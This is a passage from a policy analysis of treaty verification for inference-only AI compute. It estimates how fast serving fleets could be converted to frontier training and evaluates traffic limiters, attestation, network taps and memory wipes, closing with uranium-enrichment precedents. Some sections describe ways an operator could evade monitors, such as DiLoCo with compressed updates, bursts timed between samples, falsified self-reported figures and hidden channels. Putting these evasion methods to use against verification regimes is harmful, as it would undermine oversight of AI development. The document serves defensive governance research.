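Monitoring could help where physical limits are not enough, though the tools are immature. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

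Inspectors could also check that the weights in serving pods never change. Prime Intellect, whose model did change, had to confirm that contributors used the right version. Its validators did this by recomputing part of the work from the finished text, which was up to a hundred times faster than generating the text. A treaty body could adapt this method, but it would need access to the approved model and samples of its output, both of which interconnect limits were meant to let developers keep private.

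## How fast a serving fleet could be turned into a training cluster

The fifth premise requires that the other parties have time to react when someone breaks the limit. That time is the conversion time plus the length of the training run. Arms-control experts call the comparable period for a nuclear weapon the breakout time. The conversion time depends mainly on what the owner of a serving fleet has to change.

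- A training-ready fleet consists of standard servers on a full training network. The owner only has to change the software.
- A pod-only fleet has standard chips with fast links inside each pod but no training network between pods. The owner has to add network cards, switches, optical modules and cables.
- An inference-only fleet has chips that cannot train large models at a useful speed. The owner has to replace them.

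A fleet still counts as training-ready if its training network is installed and only a switch limits each pod to 1 megabit a second, because the owner can remove the limit by turning the switch.

### Changing the software

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that DeepSeek uses all its servers to answer users when demand is high during the day, and moves some to research and training each night. Over one day in February 2025, the service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s. If all 278 were available around the clock, an average of 410 chips were free for other work without turning away users. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's training, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day and reach 10^24 FLOP in 83 days.

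Reinforcement learning systems switch far more often, because many of them generate text and update the weights on the same chips. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these systems spent between 0.2 and 3.6 per cent of their total time moving one program's data out and the other's in, in tests on small machines with up to eight GPUs. The switch also changes how the chips share the model, because training needs more memory. In one test, eight H200s each generated text independently but worked in pairs for training.

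According to *ModelLess* (2026), training jobs typically save their progress at regular points and can wait for minutes after an interruption, while an online service has to recover within seconds. An owner who borrows serving chips for training can therefore return them when users need them and lose only the work since the last save.

Starting a large job takes modestly longer than starting a small one. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system that recovers from a failure in about half a minute, including 6 seconds to detect it, 7 to start the software and 16 to reconnect the chips and reload the model. Going from 16 to 128 chips made the connection stage 27 per cent longer, or 2.3 times as long with ordinary PyTorch software. If the PyTorch figure held for each further eightfold increase, connecting 100,000 chips would take about 14 times as long as connecting 128, which would probably still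 be a matter of minutes.

Faulty equipment would probably cause more delay than the software. A weak cable may slow one copy of a model during serving, but in ordinary training it can slow the whole cluster. According to Nvidia, xAI began training on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 19 days after the first rack arrived, including the time spent installing equipment. A practised operator could probably convert a training-ready fleet within hours, while one whose fleet had never trained a model might need a week or two. These are estimates, since DeepSeek's nightly switches between serving and training involve at most a few thousand chips.

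Fleets have become easier to convert. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance kept separate clusters in 2020, with V100 chips for training and weaker T4s for serving. It proposes lending idle serving machines to training jobs, but only about a fifth of the jobs could run on any type of GPU. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, now describes the company's Fairwater data centres as part of a "fungible fleet" that can run any workload. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that Microsoft would use these sites to train models, generate data and serve customers. If an agreement came into force, many of the largest serving sites would therefore already have a training network.

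### Adding a network

The cluster in *K2-V2* (2025) shows what a full training network involves. Each server has eight H200s and eight network cards of 400 gigabits a second, and all the cards can send at full speed at once. For 100,000 chips, a network of this kind would need about three layers of switches, the number at Colossus. Each chip would need the equivalent of one cable per layer, with an optical module at each end:

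100,000 chips × 3 layers = 300,000 cables

300,000 cables × 2 ends = 600,000 optical modules

The owner would also need about 3,900 switches with 128 ports each. Some of the shorter cables could be copper, which would reduce the number of modules.

A violator could manage with a much smaller network. In the Llama example, averaging gradients takes about 1 gigabyte a second per chip, and a 400-gigabit card carries 50 gigabytes a second. With one card per server instead of eight, a pod of 128 chips could send 800 gigabytes a second, six times the rate required. This network would take 37,500 cables and 75,000 modules. *Rail-only* (2023) also finds a lot of unused equipment in standard training networks. Its leaner design would cost 38 to 77 per cent less for the same performance.

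Even the ordinary network might be enough for training, since every server needs some connection for customers' requests and stored files. Exchanging Llama's gradients would take about 66 gigabits a second for each of a pod's 16 servers, or twice that if the pods average them in a ring. With a ring and one 100-gigabit card per server, each training step would take 1.3 to 2.3 times as long, depending on how much of the exchange overlapped with computation, provided the switches behind the cards could carry the traffic. Leaving out the training network therefore doesn't make a fleet pod-only unless something also limits its ordinary network.

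The conversion would take days to months with the parts on hand. xAI and Nvidia built Colossus in 122 days, and doubling it took another 92, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft's Atlanta site, which has about five million network connections, took about 90 days from receiving equipment to running a real workload. All these figures include installing servers, which a pod-only fleet already has. If one technician needs ten minutes to lay and test a cable, a team of 200 working eight-hour days would finish the smaller network's cables in four days and the full network's in a month. Opening 12,500 servers to fit the cards would add several days.

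Getting the parts could take longer. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* reported that large buyers were waiting 20 weeks for fibre cable and small ones up to a year. Lasers for optical modules have also been scarce. Nvidia had reserved so many of one type that delivery times stretched to 2027 or later, according to TrendForce research cited in ServerNews' *Дефицит добрался и до лазеров*. Lumentum, a large supplier, has sold out its optoelectronic products through early 2029, and its chief executive says new factory capacity takes three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*.

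Joining distant sites would require different equipment, which also has long delivery times. The network operator RETN says it now waits 12 to 15 months, and sometimes 18, for optical equipment that once arrived within three months, according to IT之家's November 2026 report *AI 热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半*. Leading suppliers are quoting delivery dates as late as 2028, according to ServerNews' *Dell’Oro Group*.

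These waits are weak protection against a state. They result from a building boom that a halt to frontier training might well end. A state could also stockpile parts before signing an agreement or take them from other data centres. Manufacturers shipped 10 million modules of 400 gigabits or more in a single quarter, according to a Cignal AI count reported in RCR Wireless' *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (2026). The full network for 100,000 chips would use 6 per cent of that, and the smaller one less than 1 per cent.

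Optical circuit switches could remove most of the manual work. They direct light from one fibre to another, so an operator can join or separate groups of servers by command instead of moving cables. *TopoOpt* (2022) proposes training networks built from optical switches and patch panels, and estimates that an ideal conventional network would cost 3.2 times as much on average. If a pod-only fleet already had such switches and fibres between its pods, its owner could connect the pods within minutes.

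Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent for a government abandoning such limits. An agreement would gain more time by requiring the removal of switches, modules and cables than by requiring that they be turned off.

### What an owner saves by leaving the network out

The network between servers makes up about 19 or 20 per cent of the price of a SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard cluster design, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Another expert cited there puts the share at 10 to 20 per cent for A100 clusters. Leaving the network out of a billion-dollar cluster would therefore save $100 million to $200 million. Leaving out a lean training network would save less. If the network starts at 20 per cent of the price and *Rail-only*'s reductions apply, it makes up only about 5 to 13 per cent of the cheaper cluster's price.

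Adding the network later would not be expensive for a state either. Cignal AI's figures imply an average price of about $500 per module, so the modules would cost about $300 million for the full network and less than $40 million for the smaller one, not counting switches, cards and labour.

The owner would lose the option of training when demand is low. DeepSeek's free capacity was about 18 per cent of its fleet's time, worth nearly $20,000 a day at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Li and colleagues found in simulations that lending out serving machines and using jobs that grow and shrink to fit the free chips could together raise the use of ByteDance's clusters by up to 26.9 per cent. A pod-only fleet could recover some of this loss by running inference jobs that can wait until night.

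The loss of flexibility may matter more to large cloud companies. Nadella warned in the interview that if a company builds for one model architecture, a single breakthrough could make its whole network design obsolete. A business that only sells inference might leave out the training network to save 10 or 20 per cent, but companies like Microsoft have a reason to pay for it even if they rarely use it.

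### Replacing the chips

How quickly an inference-only fleet could be converted depends on whether training-capable chips still exist and who holds them. An existing data centre already has the building, power and cooling that take up much of the time in a new project. Colossus took 122 days from the start of the project to the start of training, and the first rack arrived only 19 days before training began. A state with 100,000 training chips in storage could therefore probably swap them for its serving chips in three weeks to four months, if they suited the building's power and cooling.

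If the chips had to come from a factory, the conversion time would depend on how fast the factory could make them. Huawei planned to make 400,000 of its two main AI chips in 2025, and at that rate 100,000 would take about three months. If no factory was still making training chips, a state would first have to set up production, which could take years. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods would work poorly against a state that openly spent years building its own unregulated chips.

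A violator using reinforcement learning would not have to replace the whole fleet. In INTELLECT-2, generating text took 82 per cent of the computing. If the work were divided the same way and both kinds of chip were equally fast, 18,000 training chips could update the weights while 82,000 inference-only chips generated text. The inference-only chips would still have to accept new weights often enough for the training to work.

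### How much warning the other parties would have

The available warning can be written as:

warning time = conversion time + run time − time until others notice

The run time is the size of the run divided by the fleet's speed. For 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as Meta's H100s did:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

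The table adds three possible conversion times: one day for a training-ready fleet, 30 days for a pod-only fleet with parts in stock, and 120 days for a fleet that needs new chips. Each total is the most warning the other parties could get, and they would get it only if they noticed the conversion on its first day.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Run alone | With 1 day of conversion | With 30 days | With 120 days |
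|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 1.3 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 4 days | 33 days | 123 days |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 30 days | 59 days | 149 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 146 days | 175 days | 265 days |

With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, nearly all the warning time comes from the conversion, because the training run could be over before inspectors had arranged a visit. The violator would not need the whole fleet, since 10,000 chips could finish the run in three days. An agreement with such a low threshold would have to rely on pod-only or inference-only fleets, and inspectors would have to notice the conversion.

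With a threshold of 5 × 10^26, most of the warning time would come from the length of the training run. Even a training-ready fleet would need about 145 days, so inspectors who visited every few weeks would have several chances to discover the run. Breakdowns would lengthen it. IBM lost less than 10 per cent of its time to failures in training runs of 30 days or more, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). A loss of 10 per cent would extend the run to about 161 days, though a much larger cluster might fail more often.

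Faster chips and larger fleets would shorten the training run. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, and a million chips would reach it in about six days. An agreement that relied on long runs to provide warning would therefore also have to limit the size of each country's training-ready fleet.

A violator might also start from a partly trained model. Suppose a developer had completed 80 per cent of a 5 × 10^26 run and saved the weights and optimiser state before the agreement took effect. The same 100,000 chips could finish the run in 29 days. The owner of a secret run that was interrupted could likewise hide the saved model and resume later. The parties would therefore need to account for unfinished models as well as chips.

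### What outsiders could notice

The next table gives rough conversion times based on the evidence above, along with the signs that each kind of conversion would produce.

| Fleet | Conversion time | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|
| Training-ready | Hours to two weeks | Perhaps a drop in service |
| Pod-only, parts in stock | One week to three months | Technicians in the halls, servers out of use |
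| Pod-only, parts on order | Five months to more than a year | Orders and deliveries as well |
| Inference-only, training chips in stock | Three weeks to four months | Deliveries of servers, a large drop in service |
| Inference-only, no training chips available | Possibly years | New chip production |

Purchases would give the earliest warning, but the modules and switches for a training network also have ordinary uses, and a buyer could split the order among several companies or claim it was for another data centre. Replacing chips would be harder to disguise, because 100,000 of them would fill 12,500 servers and few companies can make such chips.

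Cabling work would be obvious to anyone inside the halls but would not show up in satellite images. Fitting cards would also take servers out of use, though the owner could work on small groups of servers at a time and keep most of the service running.

If an owner suddenly moved a whole commercial fleet to training, customers would notice within minutes. The owner could make a partial move less obvious by raising prices, limiting free use or switching to a smaller model, and could blame any delays on a breakdown. A fleet that served only the owner's government might have no outside customers to notice.

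Training might also use more electricity. Scher and Thiergart give an illustrative example in which chips use 40 per cent of their computing capacity in training and 20 per cent in inference. The owner could hide that difference by training at half speed, but a 145-day run would then take 290 days.

A training-ready fleet could avoid most of these signs by training only on chips that users didn't need. If a fleet of 100,000 chips had as much idle time as DeepSeek's, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 157 days with no drop in service. ByteDance's serving cluster used about 65 per cent of its GPUs on average and close to 95 per cent at peak. With that pattern, the same run would take about 96 days. In both cases the software would have to add and release chips through the day, which would make training somewhat less efficient. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than a year under either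 pattern.

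## Checking that chips and clusters stay inference-only

A long conversion time only helps the other parties if they notice the conversion soon after it begins. For a fleet with limits at its pod boundaries, inspectors would have to establish that:

1. the operator has declared every chip;
2. the inspectors know every link that leaves a pod;
3. the limit on each link works and has the agreed value;
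4. nobody has changed any of this since the last check.

If the limit is in the chips instead, inspectors have to confirm that the chips match the approved design. The table lists the main methods and what each would reveal about the operator's business to the verifier (the inspecting side).

| Method | What it can establish | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras and seals | Which chips and cables are present, and whether anyone has moved them | Size and layout of the site |
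| Traffic monitor or limiter | How much data crosses the boundary | Traffic volumes, which hint at the models in use |
| Signed reports from chips (attestation) | Which chips are present and what firmware they run | Chip identities and firmware versions |
| Network taps with recomputation | Whether outputs came from the declared model | Fingerprints of the traffic, while weights and prompts enter an isolated facility |
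| Memory wipes | That a pod keeps nothing from earlier work | Amount of memory |

None of these methods finds chips at a secret site. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, which are more likely to reveal such a site.

### Inspections, cameras and seals

To check pod limits, the start-up Lucid Computing proposes cameras, purpose-built enclosures around the servers, random inspections and countermeasures against wireless links. Its *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* also proposes that inspectors open the machines at least once, at the start, to look for undeclared network parts.

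Inspectors don't need to check every pod to find a large violation. A fleet of 100,000 chips has about 781 pods of 128. If the operator has secretly joined 100 of them and inspectors check 30 at random, the chance that they find at least one altered pod is about:

1 − (1 − 100 ÷ 781)^30 ≈ 98 per cent

If the operator has joined only ten pods, the chance falls to about 32 per cent. But ten pods of H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations at the efficiency of Meta's Llama run, so inspectors would have many more opportunities to check.

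Visits alone work badly at lower thresholds. The 100 joined pods would reach 10^24 operations in little more than two days, and the operator could restore the old cabling before the next visit. Between visits, inspectors have to rely on cameras and on seals, which are tags or strips that show whether someone has opened a cabinet or unplugged a cable. A state might learn to copy a seal or send false pictures from a camera. Inspectors can make this harder by using several kinds of device from different makers and by arriving unannounced.

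Inference-only chips are harder to inspect by eye, because two chips in identical packages can contain different circuits. Inspectors would have to test a random sample in a laboratory. If the operator had replaced 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one replacement. Trying to run a training program on the chips would be a weaker test, since a failure might only mean that the inspectors lacked the right software. Apple's Neural Engine, for example, lacked training software until Kumaresan and others wrote it.

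### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested on real chips whether traffic volume can reveal training. They used two Microsoft Azure cloud servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server counted bytes and packets both on the link and inside the server, and a database collected the counts every 15 seconds. The alarm rules were set to flag sustained traffic above about 1 megabyte a second and totals above 2 gigabytes in an hour.

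They ran two training jobs that broke the hypothetical agreement. One fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights) for 400 steps, and the other fine-tuned a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The permitted jobs generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with a third model.

Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, though a separate comparison in the same report gives about 1 gigabyte a second. Text serving averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, at least 100,000 times less than training. None of the permitted jobs crossed the alarm threshold except when loading models. Image generation came closest, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second.

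These gaps would probably be smaller in a commercial data centre. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's comparison, the test servers handled only one text or image request every two seconds. They estimate that a busy 72-chip unit serving DeepSeek-R1 would exchange 1.4 megabytes a second with the outside, or 5 gigabytes an hour, which would set off both alarms. The training jobs also used a layout in which the servers fetch each other's weights at every step, which produces about 50% more traffic than ordinary gradient averaging.

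Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to hide a training run with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

This was the simplest version of the method. Newer versions compress the updates and spread them over time. With the compression used in Covenant-72B, one update for an 8-billion-weight model would shrink from 16 gigabytes to about 0.2, a tenth of the alarm's hourly limit. The monitor might therefore miss a well-disguised training run for a small model. Training runs for frontier models are harder to hide, since a compressed update for DeepSeek-R1 would still be about 18 gigabytes and would take nine hours to send within the limit.

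The experiment has other limits, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge themselves:

- The prototype had only four chips, and its models fitted on one or two of them, unlike the large models that production systems serve.
- The A100s were a version without NVLink, so the links inside each server were about 20 times slower than in a well-equipped one.
- The monitor took a sample only every 15 seconds, so an operator could time short bursts to fall between samples. The hourly total would still catch large transfers, and a hard cap on the link does not depend on sampling at all.
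- The monitor was software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that an average developer could make it report false figures without much effort.

The last of these matters most for an agreement between rivals. Under their protocol, the operator confirms that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has tampered with the figures. In the weakest version the verifier takes the operator's word for this, while the stronger version uses security hardware in the server to prove it.

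The prototype is already useful to an operator who wants others to believe its claims. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install such a monitor in a couple of person-weeks, with no new equipment. The reports contain traffic volumes but no prompts, outputs or weights.

### Limiters outside the operator's control

Moving the limiter into separate equipment can reduce the need for trust. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, did this with programmable network cards. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite its limiter as support for their approach but give no measurements from it. The operator can still access a card inside its own server, so inspectors would have to secure the card and its firmware too.

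A separate box on the cable is easier to supervise, but rival governments would have to agree on who makes it. Lucid Computing suggests installing two in series, one made by each side. The slower box sets the speed, so each government only has to trust its own box to enforce the cap. Operators could encrypt all traffic before it reaches the boxes so that neither government could read it there.

Lucid Computing's full design combines such limiters with a router that sends each user request to a random pod. Pods could not contact each other directly, and a violator could not choose which pod received a message. This is meant to defeat pipelines, in which each pod has to pass its results to a specific next pod. The pods would contain only the model, so an AI agent's web searches and other tools would have to run elsewhere.

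The company estimates that its design would make it at least 350 times more expensive to train a model with 60 trillion weights, which it assumes is about ten times the size of today's frontier models. The company used an AI model to generate the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design.

The proposed cap is also loose. It allows a rack of 72 chips 125 megabytes a second each way, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's limit for a 128-chip pod. Much of the claimed protection comes from the size of the forbidden model, whose training state would fill 36 to 71 racks, but a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would fit into one. If training that smaller model reduced traffic as much as Covenant-72B did, it would need about 61 megabytes a second, half of what the cap allows. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller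 than the current frontier.

Random routing would also burden the operator with extra computation. The next turn of a conversation would usually reach a pod without the stored KV cache, and that pod would have to process the whole history again. Lucid Computing allows for this extra processing when it sets the bandwidth cap, but the chips still have to do it.

### Signed reports from the chips

Attestation lets a verifier check a chip remotely. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that is supposed to stay on the chip. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip returns that number with a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with the key. A correct signature shows that the reply is new and comes from a registered chip. If the firmware contains the limit on connections, the fingerprint also shows whether the operator has replaced that firmware.

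This would make it much easier to track declared chips and would reveal little about the work they do. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, which could make extra keys or leave a way around the limit. A state also has unlimited physical access to its own chips and might extract a key. To make extraction harder, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a secure enclosure to the security processor that Petrie and Aarne propose.

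Equipment closer to the chip could also detect training that stays within a pod, which a limit at the pod's boundary cannot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of counting the combined operations of several accelerators. Other proposals would package small monitoring chips with the accelerator's memory to track the data moving in and out. Both approaches would require new hardware and give the manufacturer a larger role than a box on a cable does.

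### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

Traffic volume says nothing about which model is running, so a limiter can't detect reinforcement learning that uses permitted inference. A network tap copies the traffic itself for later checking. In Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the proposal is to put taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside. A check would work as follows:

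1. A device behind each tap computes a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original, and any change to the data gives a different one.
2. The verifier stores the hashes but not the traffic.
3. Later, the verifier picks some records at random and requires the operator to send the original data to an isolated facility.
4. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, then runs the declared model on the recorded prompts and compares the answers.

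If an operator falsifies 460 records and the verifier samples 1 per cent of all records at random, there is about a 99 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one falsified record. Repeating checks also raises the chance of detection. In a simulation run with *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, a device hid one training step among ordinary inference. A single check had about a 46 per cent chance of catching it, and ten checks had more than a 99.7 per cent chance. The simulation used synthetic records, so it does not show that real training would be as easy to recognise.

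A verifier who recomputes outputs also has to decide whether two answers match. Accelerators add numbers in varying orders, and the rounding errors can change a model's output slightly. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* proposes rerunning the work on hardware identical to the operator's, which can pin down the exact conditions that produced an output. Because this relies on the operator's own technology to check the operator, Cankaya also proposes isolating the duplicate hardware and adding a replay device that the verifier controls, though that device makes a less exact comparison.

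*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. The design separates the fast, complicated hardware used for recomputation from small, simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what information may leave. The verification facility has no outside network connection. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim mathematically without revealing the data behind it, could replace the facility if they improve enough.

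Even so, recomputation exposes more sensitive data than any other method. Both the model weights and samples of users' conversations have to enter the facility, and the operator has to trust that only the verdict leaves it. According to Lucid Computing, the main reason to start with traffic limits instead is that it is hard to create a facility both sides trust.

Checking the content of a serving pod's computation could let inspectors notice if the pod ran a model with altered weights or received weight changes disguised as prompts. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking only broad totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, would probably not be enough.

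### How fast a tap can record

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether existing equipment can hash a 400-gigabit link in real time. The number of packets matters as much as the amount of data, because each packet needs its own hash. At the smallest Ethernet packet size, a full link carries about 595 million packets a second.

A server with a 32-core processor could not keep up with small packets arriving over a real cable. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, its two fastest hashing methods kept up with a nearly full link. AI data centres often use packets of up to 9,000 bytes for large transfers. The hashing hardware on Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card was much slower, levelling off at about 162 gigabits a second because the card had to move every packet through its memory twice. These tests used traffic generated by a second machine, so they don't show how the system would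 handle traffic from a working AI cluster.

Using a whole server for every fast link would take up a lot of space, and links of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits a second are already coming into use. Amodo Design plans to try programmable circuits, which could be much smaller. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether a tap that splits off part of the light in a fibre link inside a cluster would weaken the signal enough to need amplifying.

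An interconnect limit would remove most of this difficulty. A pod limited to 1 megabyte a second sends out at most 86 gigabytes a day. The operator could store all of it, and an ordinary processor could hash it. For 781 pods, the total would be about 67 terabytes a day in each direction. Only the links that load models would then need fast taps.

### Wiping a pod's memory

A limiter or tap at the boundary doesn't prevent a pod from training a model by itself over several months. Regular memory wipes could, if only approved models may be reloaded over the fast link. Reloading the 10.7 terabytes of training state for a model like DeepSeek-R1 would take about 124 days at 1 megabyte a second. To continue training after a wipe, a violator would have to find a way to resume from a much smaller record of its progress.

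To check that a machine has wiped its memory, the verifier sends it a random starting number. The machine uses this number to calculate a long series of values that fills its memory. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. That is long enough to read a stored value but not to recalculate it, so a machine that answers correctly in time must have filled its memory and overwritten what was there.

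Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of this method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The Pi overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. From the H200 results, Amodo Design estimates that the method would take 43 minutes on a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system without its disks, and about 24 hours with them. Amodo Design corrected an earlier version of this calculation, which had left out part of the security requirement.

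Wiping a tray for 43 minutes every day would take up about 3 per cent of its working time. A 24-hour wipe once a month would take up about the same share, but would give a violator a month to train between wipes. Moving the disks out of the pod would avoid the long wipe, though the pod would lose its local store of KV caches and models.

The wipe also has to be nearly complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that more than 99.99 per cent of a server rack's memory must be wiped, and doubts that this is achievable. In a rack with 30 terabytes of memory, less than 3 gigabytes could be left unwiped. Amodo Design expects to reduce the unwiped memory to less than a gibibyte, but if that figure applies to each of the rack's 18 trays, the total could still exceed the limit.

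### Cooperative operators and hostile states

All the published measurements come from people testing their own equipment. They show that a cooperative company could easily demonstrate that its traffic looks like serving, and that most parts of a stricter system work on a small scale. A company that falsified its reports would risk a leak by its employees and a penalty under national law, but a government breaking a treaty could control who enters the building and forbid its engineers to talk.

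Tests against a determined opponent have only begun. Lucid Computing is running racks of H100 servers as a testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team sets the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a tap that the group Ulyssean prototyped in 2025. *Fides* summarizes an Amodo Design status report in which only four of 17 strands of work needed for taps and recomputation were active, but the summary is second-hand and slightly inconsistent.

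*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* assesses which methods could withstand a state after a year of preparation. It includes physically removing the fast links and limiting bandwidth to as little as 100 kilobits a second, a tenth of Scher and Thiergart's limit. Recomputation "probably" qualifies, though it is unclear whether hidden messages could be kept below 1 per cent of traffic. These are forecasts, but it is plausible that the first two methods would hold up better than recomputation, because inspectors can see that a cable is missing without trusting the operator's software.

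Hidden links remain the main weakness of the simplest methods. An operator might send data over a management network, a power line or a radio signal that nobody monitors. The countermeasures are to cover every known network, inspect the machines and shield the pods. Inspectors can't prove that no other channel exists, but they don't need to find every faint signal. A channel that carries a few kilobytes a second adds little to a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, and one fast enough to train a frontier model needs equipment in many pods.

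Undeclared chips are a more serious gap, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* places outside its scope. A hidden cluster of a thousand H100s would be 1 per cent the size of the 100,000-chip fleet, and no monitor on the declared pods would detect it directly. Taps and recomputation could make it less useful by catching declared pods that generate training text for it with unapproved weights. If the pods used only an approved model, the text would pass the check, and inspectors would have to find out who was receiving it and why.

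## Enrichment limits and reactor design as nuclear precedents

The equipment that makes fuel for nuclear power stations can also make material for bombs. Some nuclear agreements limit how much uranium a country may enrich and to what level. Others change a reactor's design so that it produces less material suitable for weapons. Both approaches allow civilian use while making it harder to produce material for weapons. An inference-only limit would similarly try to let AI chips serve models while making them harder to use for frontier training.

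### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent U-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with about 5 per cent U-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

Enrichment plants separate the two forms by weight. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. Each centrifuge passes its enriched gas forward to the next and its depleted gas back to the one before.

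Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), calculates that enriching natural uranium to 93 per cent U-235 takes 202 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of product if the waste contains 0.3 per cent U-235. A plant that starts from power-station fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of it and only 58 more SWU, because making the fuel already took the other 71 per cent of the work.

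The table extends this comparison to other starting points. The figures for 3.67 and 20 per cent come from the same formula.

| U-235 in the starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 93% | Share of work already done | SWU still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 | 0% | 202 |
| 3.67% | 27.5 | 64% | 72 |
| 5% | 19.7 | 71% | 58 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 90% | 20 |
| 60% | 1.55 | 97% | 5.3 |

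Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because that is when most of the unwanted atoms are removed. The Washington Institute's *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (2023) illustrates this with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of which are U-235. Removing 860 atoms of U-238 raises the share of U-235 to 5 per cent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 per cent, and removing only 27 more raises it to roughly weapons grade.

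An operator can make weapons-grade uranium in a cascade built for fuel by feeding enriched uranium back through the same machines, a method known as batch recycling. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, so production can start within days. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated this method for a typical first-generation machine.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

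Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The agreement's nuclear limits are in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main site | 5,060 of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
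| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground site | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |

The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the negotiations, it was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association (2024). The limits would keep it at a year or more for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The agreement does not mention this target.

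A rough calculation shows how the limits add up to about a year. The permitted stockpile contained some 203 kilograms of uranium, enough for 7.4 kilograms at 93 per cent. Holdren's figure for an efficient bomb is about 25 kilograms, so Iran would have had to make the other 17.6 from natural uranium:

(7.4 × 72) + (17.6 × 202) ≈ 4,100 SWU

Iran's oldest centrifuges each do about 0.8 to 1 separative work units (SWU) a year, so 5,060 of them would need 10 to 12 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, plus any time spent rearranging the pipes. With an unlimited stockpile of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, the same machines would have needed only four or five months. The cap on centrifuges would therefore have delayed a bomb much less without the cap on stored uranium.

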